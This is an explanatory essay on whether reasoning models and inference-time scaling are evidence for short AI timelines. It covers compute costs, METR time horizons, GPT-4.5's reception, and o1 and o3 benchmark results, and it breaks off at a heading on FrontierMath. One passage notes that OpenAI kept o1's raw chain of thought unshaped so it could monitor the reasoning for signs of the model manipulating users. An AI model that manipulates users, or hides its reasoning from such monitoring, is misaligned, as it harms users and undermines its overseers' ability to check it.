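# Reasoning models and inference-time scaling as evidence for short AI timelines

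## Three ways to spend computing power, and what a short timeline assumes

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and reward, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These models did much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and better still when they had longer to think. Improving answers by letting a model think longer is called inference-time scaling, or test-time compute scaling.

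The models appeared while several writers were arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could be only years away. Two well-known examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Some of these writers took reasoning models as support for their short timelines. Whether they were right to do so depends on how the new models changed the resources needed for progress in AI, and on what a person with a short timeline believes.

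### Training once, running many times

Compute is the field's word for the amount of calculation that goes into a model. A developer can spend it at three points.

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken the largest share of computing power. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but has not been trained to follow instructions.

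A second stage of training follows, which for reasoning models includes reinforcement learning on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model writes long attempts, and training changes its weights to favour the attempts that ended in a right answer.

Inference means running the finished model. Every token takes compute to generate, including those in the chain of thought, which many products hide from the user. A model that writes fifty pages of working before a one-line answer therefore uses far more compute than one that answers at once. A developer can also use inference compute in parallel, by running the model many times on the same question and taking the most common answer.

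Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compares these options to an employer's in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI. Pretraining is like sending an employee through more years of education, and inference is like giving the employee more time on each job. The developer pays for both stages of training once, however many customers turn up later, but somebody has to pay for inference at every use. (The division isn't perfectly clean, since a larger pretrained model usually has more weights and so costs more to run as well.)

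Ord estimates that for every tenfold increase in pretraining that a developer replaces with longer thinking, each use of the model becomes roughly ten times as expensive. He treats one generation of OpenAI's GPT models as a hundredfold rise in pretraining compute. Two generations' worth of improvement, if it came entirely from longer thinking, would therefore multiply the price of every task by 10,000. Work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. An AI system could reach human level this way and change very little for some years, until the price fell. Forecasters should say whether they mean the date when a capability exists or the date when people can afford it.

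The three uses of compute also depend on one another. According to Ord, a model's reasoning becomes incoherent when its chain of thought grows ten times longer, unless the developer has used a lot of RL to keep it on track. So developers can't just give an old model more thinking time and expect the gains to continue. The results of long thinking can also be used in training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used a large search to find better moves than its first guesses, trained itself to produce those moves without the search, and repeated the cycle many times. If a similar loop worked for general reasoning, compute that was needed at every use would be needed only once, during training, and improvements could build on each other. Ord gives this exact method perhaps a 10% chance of working, though he considers something like it a substantial possibility.

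### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

AI researchers count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory does ten times as much calculation, using algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold, or by about 1.5 OOMs.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. The price of compute also falls by a factor of about 1.4 each year, so the cost of a given result falls roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, a result that costs a thousand times too much becomes affordable in about five years. Ord warns that the threefold figure is very uncertain and that algorithmic improvements have an unknown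 limit.

The same essay explains a kind of chart that became common with o1. OpenAI plotted the model's accuracy against compute, with each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplying compute by the same factor, and the points rose roughly in a straight line. The invented numbers below show what such a line implies.

| Compute per question | Score | Gain over previous row | Extra compute for that gain |
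|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 10 | 35% | 15 points | 9 |
| 100 | 50% | 15 points | 90 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 15 points | 900 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 15 points | 9,000 |

On a logarithmic cost axis these five rows lie evenly spaced along a straight line. But each gain of 15 points takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before, and the last takes a thousand times as much as the first. Charts of Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, have the logarithm on the vertical axis, where it has the opposite effect: it makes explosive growth look sedate. (No real score can pass 100%, so the line on a cost chart eventually flattens into an S-shape. Ord finds that it tends to look straight between about 20% and 80%.)

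Pretraining was inefficient in much the same way as inference-time scaling. Ord calculates that halving a model's remaining error at predicting text takes about a million times as much compute, or about an 11% reduction for each tenfold increase. Yet the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times more compute, and users experienced both as large improvements. The straight line does mean that future progress depends on growth in effective compute. In the table, a developer that multiplies its effective compute by ten every year gains 15 points every year, and a developer whose effective compute stops growing gains nothing.

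A change in the line itself would be better news. If a new model reaches the same scores at a third of the cost, the line moves to the left, which is useful but saves only a constant factor. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, is worth much more. To detect any of these changes, a developer has to test the old and new models at the same cost. The slope of a single line isn't enough because, as Ord points out, running an ordinary model thousands of times and keeping the best answer also produces a roughly straight line.

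### The time horizon

Benchmark scores are a poor basis for forecasting dates, since nobody knows what a further 15 points would let a model do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

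METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes an average of the successful times. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the human task length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

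Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability $p$ gives the formula in a note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026):

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The bracket equals one quarter for an 80% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the 80% horizon drops to seven and a half minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in reliability.

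The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, but people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work independently. One of the original paper's main authors stresses this distinction in a further note from METR (2026). When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to somebody who already knows the project.

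The choice of tasks matters more for timelines. METR built the original suite from self-contained problems that a computer can score automatically, which are also the problems where RL is easiest to apply. The time horizon therefore tracks progress on tasks where reasoning models would be expected to do best. Epoch AI, an AI trends research group, found its clearest signs of acceleration in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

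### The parts of a timeline premise

A transition plan is a published account of how the world could or should get from today's AI to superintelligence. It can be a scenario or a recommendation, as long as it was written to inform choices about that transition. Every plan has a timeline premise, an assumption about when AI will reach some named level of capability. The premise combines a date, a rate of progress that leads to that date, and a mechanism that sustains the rate until then.

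The predicted date depends on how fast the horizon doubles. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and an author expects the decisive change when the horizon reaches a working month, about 167 hours. That would take 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR originally reported for the years since 2019, the wait is a little over four years. If it doubles every four months, the wait is about two and a half years.

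Errors in the starting level shift a forecast less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the faster rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam claims that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those on real tasks inside OpenAI, but even that gap is about five doublings, or 20 months. He also argues that the horizon on real tasks is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed, which is a more serious objection because the resulting error gets larger every year.

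Extrapolating a rate of progress requires a reason to expect that rate to continue, and reasoning models matter most as a possible reason. Ord told 80,000 Hours that AI companies have often argued that pretraining in particular doesn't have to keep producing gains, as long as some kind of scaling does. He finds the argument sensible as far as it goes, but he sees no reason why the new kind of scaling should improve models at the same rate as the old one, and some reasons to expect a lower rate.

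Scaling isn't the only possible source of progress, either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI systems that help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, but if the figure is correct, an author could be right about the date for reasons that have little to do with longer thinking.

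### When a new development counts as evidence

An event supports a hypothesis when it was more likely to happen if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds of the hypothesis are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these two likelihoods.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. They also think a new scaling path would appear with probability 0.6 if timelines are short and 0.3 if they are long. If one then appears, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability of short timelines rises from one half to two thirds.

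The answer depends heavily on the second likelihood. Someone who thinks that rich companies would probably have found a new use for their chips in either case might raise it from 0.3 to 0.5, which would bring the probability of short timelines to only 55%. They must also accept that the probability would have fallen if no new path had appeared, to about 36% on the original numbers.

Considering only two hypotheses is a simplification. After reasoning models arrived, Ord came to think that explosive progress and a long delay were both more plausible, and his range of credible dates widened rather than simply moving earlier.

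Still, the arithmetic suggests what to ask of any plan whose author cites reasoning models as support:

1. Did the author predict the development beforehand? The 0.6 has to come from what the short-timeline view implied before the event. It is very easy to supply a high likelihood afterwards, particularly for an event as loosely described as "a new way to scale".
2. Would somebody with a longer timeline have predicted it too? If so, the ratio is close to 1 and the event should change few minds, however impressive it is.
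3. Can the gain be repeated? A single jump raises the level of capability, but the premise needs a rate that lasts until the date.

The compute used for RL shows why the last question is hard to answer early on. If RL takes 1% of a developer's training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third brings it to eleven times the original. The early increases take relatively little compute because RL started from such a small share, and they provide little evidence about what happens once RL is a large part of the total.

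In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) compared expectations of this sort with what happened. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, largely because developers were scaling up RL, and perhaps fast enough to reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Developers did scale up RL, and progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt found no very large jump.

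## GPT-4.5 and the reports that pretraining was slowing

In November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements than AI companies had hoped for. These smaller improvements gave the companies a reason to look for gains in RL and longer thinking.

The reports centred on Orion, OpenAI's internal name for the very large model it was training to succeed GPT-4. The Information, quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, reported that Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that some OpenAI employees doubted it was any better at coding. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic in a report that NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. It said that Google's next Gemini model was falling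 short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost called for. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and gave no test scores.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and championed scaling there, then left in 2024 to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters article, reported his on-the-record view that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That December he gave a reason at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet", and called data the fossil fuel of AI (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). According to a press report that Low (2024) copied, he also said that existing data could still take AI further.

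### How much text there is

Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. They imply that training text should grow with model size, so a shortage of text would eventually make extra compute less useful. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when such a shortage would occur, and the researchers later revised the estimate using 2024 figures.

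They start from Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their central estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is of poor quality, and they think developers can train on only 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. But training on the same text several times may be worth as much as having three to five times more of it. After these adjustments, the useful stock is around 400 trillion tokens.

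The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Using up the stock would take a fortyfold increase, or a little over four years at that rate. This gives a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. A model trained on the whole stock would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute), some 2,000 times the usual estimates for GPT-4.

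A shortage of particular kinds of text might explain Orion's troubles in 2024, even though the total amount of text can't. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed a lack of code, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told TIME that good data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Villalobos and colleagues also list possible ways around the limit on total text, including text written by AI models, data from other domains and methods that learn more from each token. Aschenbrenner had discussed the same limit before any of these reports.

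### An early objection

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had long warned of obstacles to scaling, but in December 2024 they replied in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. They argued that developers had already used most of the readily available data by the time of GPT-4, so further scaling was always going to take new ideas. In their view, scaling would look exhausted only if developers had tried many such ideas and failed. They suggested that training on YouTube videos themselves, instead of on transcripts, might still work.

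They accepted that companies had trained larger models and not released them, but thought this proved little. The models might have been underwhelming, but a training run can also fail for technical reasons, particularly when spread across several data centres, and a developer may need longer to fine-tune the result. OpenAI did face the problem of spreading out a run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for Orion.

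Narayanan and colleagues also distrusted the people making the announcements. Sutskever had good reason to praise scaling while OpenAI needed money, and to announce its end once he was competing with much less capital. The same caution applies to the denials, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also had a company to finance when he answered the reports by posting "There is no wall".

### What OpenAI released

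OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* noted that some people saw it as a bellwether for traditional training. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimates that it used about ten times GPT-4's compute, with roughly five times as many parameters (the weights) and twice as much data. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁶.

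OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the new model with GPT-4o, the company's much cheaper general-purpose model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
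| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table. It answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o or o3-mini, and it quadrupled GPT-4o's score in mathematics. But o3-mini's mathematics score was more than double GPT-4.5's, at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

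Altman warned at the launch that the model "won't crush benchmarks", as Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported. He also said it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for about 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. In informal polls by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, however, most people preferred GPT-4o's writing. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a considerably smaller model, outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas. Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

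Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that returns were falling. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said that OpenAI projects each new model's performance from earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 had matched its projection. He said "we are seeing the same returns" but gave no figures. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report that Orion missed the company's *desired* performance, because a model can match a forecast and still be a disappointing product.

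### Failing laws, unimpressed users or a cheaper alternative

One explanation for the disappointment is that the scaling laws were failing. Ten times the compute would then reduce prediction error by less than it used to, perhaps because the right kinds of text had run short. That would weaken the case for any short timeline that depends on further pretraining.

Another explanation is that the scaling laws were holding but users noticed the gains less. At the rate Ord calculated, Orion's tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11%, compared with about 19% for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People who expected Orion to repeat that jump were comparing it with a step nearly twice as large. OpenAI had also spent two years improving its smaller models through better post-training (everything after pretraining), so most users were moving to GPT-4.5 from GPT-4o, a tougher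 comparison than the original GPT-4.

tmychow tried to measure the effect of pretraining alone. Meta released eight Llama 3 text models of very different sizes within eight months, a period too short for algorithms to improve much. tmychow fitted their benchmark scores to their pretraining compute and extrapolated the curve to GPT-4.5, which landed on the trend or above it. But the comparison uses an unofficial estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, and OpenAI's post-training may have been better than Meta's, which could hide a weak return from pretraining.

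The surest test of the scaling laws is to compare a base model's prediction error with a curve that the developer fitted to smaller models before the training run. OpenAI presumably has both for GPT-4.5 but has published neither. If the laws still hold and users just notice the gains less, the error should match the curve and scores on hard benchmarks should keep rising, even if preferences in everyday chat barely change. The scores in the table fit that pattern but can't establish it.

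The remaining explanation is that developers moved their money to a cheaper source of gains. A developer could test this by giving a small and a large base model the same reasoning training and comparing the improvement per dollar. Outsiders can watch whether companies return to larger pretraining runs once reasoning training has become expensive and chips are easier to get, which they would have little reason to do if the scaling laws had failed.

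### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training became a cheaper way to improve models than pretraining. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. If both bring the same improvement, a sensible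 developer starts with post-training, even if pretraining works as well as it ever has.

Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods allow a developer to cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In the same illustration, the bill falls from $202 million to $22 million. (The tenfold figure is rough, comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.)

Epoch AI suggests several reasons why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get both gains. RL on a larger model is slower and more expensive, because the model has to generate all the attempts it learns from, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more training problems than it had. OpenAI was also short of chips and under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic in coding. Quartz reported that Altman said at the launch of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI was "out of GPUs". These reasons are plausible,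 but Epoch AI inferred them from outside the company.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the high end of each range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the 2024 total. A smaller final run is therefore poor evidence that a company is investing less in progress.

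The price advantage also shrinks as developers spend more on post-training. Once post-training costs as much as pretraining, tripling either one costs the same. Epoch AI expected developers to approach that point within about a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its benchmark scores can't show whether it used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

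### Larger runs since GPT-4.5

Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out". Epoch AI's figures roughly support this as a description of what companies were doing, since most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. But a slowdown in scaling doesn't show what a larger run would have achieved.

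Google made the most direct claim that pretraining still improved models. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, attributed the model's gains to better pretraining and post-training. He called the jump from Gemini 2.5 "as big as we've ever seen", in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces. A year earlier, according to The Decoder, Vinyals had said that each improvement from larger models took exponentially more resources. The two remarks can be reconciled, since under scaling laws steady gains have always required exponentially more compute.

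However, Google could have improved pretraining through better data or algorithms without increasing its scale, and Vinyals gave no compute figures. Outsiders disagree about the model's size. Kellogg infers from Gemini 3's high factual accuracy that it is much larger than its predecessor, while the investor Tunguz states, without giving a source, that both have a trillion parameters. If Tunguz is right, Gemini 3 shows that pretraining can still improve but provides very little evidence about the return on scale.

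xAI's Grok 4 points the other way. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had used, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms with money, in which case Grok 4 is also a poor test of the laws.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that the reports of a slowdown are better explained by labs moving to cheaper gains and users noticing less improvement than by a failure of the scaling laws. Pretraining therefore remains available as a second source of progress, though its high cost may delay it for some time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in autumn 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and that he didn't expect a new one before 2027. Such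 a run would use only about four times the compute estimated for GPT-4.5, and at Ord's rate it would cut the remaining error by about 7%. Users might again see little difference, even if the scaling laws still hold.

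## OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI had already shown the public its alternative when the press reported on Orion's troubles in November 2024. It had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlined the method. The full o1 followed on 5 December, and the company announced o3 on 20 December.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Users had known for years that a model often answers better when asked to reason step by step. OpenAI used large-scale RL to train o1 to do this well. According to the company, the model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one failed.

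OpenAI said that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It added that the limits on scaling this method differ substantially from those on scaling pretraining. It didn't elaborate, but one fairly clear difference is that a model that learns from its own attempts needs much less new internet text, although its developer needs a supply of problems with known answers.

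OpenAI kept back most of what a competitor or a forecaster would want to know. It gave no figures for the model's size or for the compute it had used, and it described neither the RL algorithm nor the training problems. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested o1-preview within a day of its release. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the testers asked how OpenAI had chosen which chains of thought to train on. They could only guess that it used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and human judgement for less formal tasks. (Four months later DeepSeek published a training algorithm for a comparable model.)

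Users couldn't see o1's raw chain of thought either, only a summary that the model wrote. OpenAI cited both safety and competitive advantage. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user, and it thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to keep its reasoning presentable. It therefore didn't want to show users the raw reasoning. Developers who paid for o1-preview also couldn't choose how long it would think, because OpenAI had fixed the amount and didn't disclose it.

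### The chart

The evidence for both scaling claims was a single chart with two panels. Both panels show o1's first-attempt accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. One panel plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for training, and the other plots it against the compute the model used while answering. The compute axes are logarithmic, and the points in both panels rise in a roughly straight line.

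OpenAI put no amounts on the compute axes. Readers can estimate the ratio of compute between two points, and so compare the slopes of the two lines. But nobody outside the company could tell whether the longest thinking cost a few cents or a few hundred dollars per question, or whether training cost one million dollars or a hundred million.

A later OpenAI chart plots o1 and o3 on the same training-compute axis. Epoch AI reads the earliest o1 point as scoring around 25% with four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. The finished o1 is one order of magnitude below o3. If the September panel plots the same training run, it covers up to a thousandfold increase in compute. That is quite a wide range for a trend to hold over, though OpenAI chose what to plot.

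One exam is also a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning. An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so each is worth nearly seven percentage points. Every answer is a whole number that a computer can check instantly, and RL works best on problems of this kind. With enough attempts per question, o1 already averaged 13.9 out of 15, so the exam had little room to show further improvement.

o1-preview's lead over conventional models depended heavily on the test. It had quadrupled GPT-4o's score in competition mathematics, but on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI puzzles it was barely ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. Solving an ARC-AGI puzzle means working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and the designers chose the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. On the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps back to detect models that have memorised the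 public puzzles, o1-preview solved 18% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%. On the public set both solved 21%, but o1-preview took more than ten times as long.

ARC Prize also pointed out that the straight line had appeared before. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier reached 43% on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o alone, by having it write 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle and checking each against the worked examples. His accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, the pattern Ord describes for repeated runs of an ordinary model. The training panel was therefore the more novel of the two panels.

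### o1 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI tested o1 on a wide range of exams. These are its main results on first attempts.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among humans | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
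| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

o1 gained 65 points over GPT-4o on AIME and 27 on GPQA, but only 3 on MMLU, where GPT-4o had little room to improve. GPQA contains an interesting contrast. In physics the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, and in biology from 61.6% to 69.2%. A plausible reason is that the physics questions need long derivations, while the biology questions depend more on knowing the relevant facts, which longer thinking can't supply.

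OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 outscored them. The company warned that this doesn't make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in every respect. It also had people compare o1-preview's and GPT-4o's answers to open-ended requests without knowing which model wrote each. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

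OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o and ran o1 at the longest thinking time available, so the scores in the table can't be used to separate the effects of training and thinking time. OpenAI also didn't publish the cost of either model's answers.

Running the model repeatedly helped further. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring system picked the best of 1,000. OpenAI also tested a version with extra programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. With the allowed 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, an average human result. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. However, 10,000 attempts are much less useful for most work outside competitions, where there is no judge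 to tell the model which submission is right.

### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 without releasing it. Sam Altman said the new models began the "next phase" of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that some people immediately asked whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

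o3 scored much higher than o1. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, lists the main results. o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2,727, which would have placed it 175th in the world, while o1's rating in September was 1,673. o3 also scored 88% on GPQA, about 25% on FrontierMath and 88% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the ARC puzzles.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, many of which would take an expert mathematician hours. No other model had solved more than 2% of them. Mark Chen said on the announcement livestream that o3 could exceed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI ran this test itself.

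ARC Prize could confirm the result because it ran the ARC-AGI test. At OpenAI's direction, it tested o3 at two levels of compute on the 100 semi-private puzzles. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with token totals divided by the number of puzzles.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
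| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | 1.3 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 13.8 | 87.5% |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both rows. In the high-compute setting, o3 therefore made about 170 times as many attempts, rather than longer ones, and OpenAI presumably chose among them by some kind of vote. The extra compute raised the score by 12 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. o3 already had most of its lead over earlier models at the lower setting, since GPT-4o had scored 5% and o1-preview 18%.

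François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, considered that lead a breakthrough. He argued that no amount of extra compute would have produced it from GPT-4, and that people would need to revise their intuitions about what AI can do. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, guided by a second model, but acknowledged that this was speculation. He also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that are very easy for people.

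There are two reasons to discount the ARC-AGI result somewhat. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. Other methods were also doing well on the benchmark by then. A large combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's competition reached 81% on the private puzzles.

### What the score cost

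The cost of those answers is harder to establish than the score because ARC Prize later recalculated it. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the figures as first published. The low-compute run on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. ARC Prize gave no price for the high-compute run and said only that it used about 172 times the compute. At the same rate, that run would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle, close to the roughly $3,000 people quoted at the time.

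ARC Prize's page now lists costs of $26 and $4,560 per semi-private puzzle, based on the prices of o3-pro, a later product. These are estimates of what a customer would have paid, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its own costs. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. By either the current or the earlier estimate, o3 at its best cost several hundred times as much as a person, although comparable scores have since become far cheaper.

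One worry is that a developer that has trained a very capable model could immediately use its training chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. The essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that this is much less plausible if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as o3 did at its high setting.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

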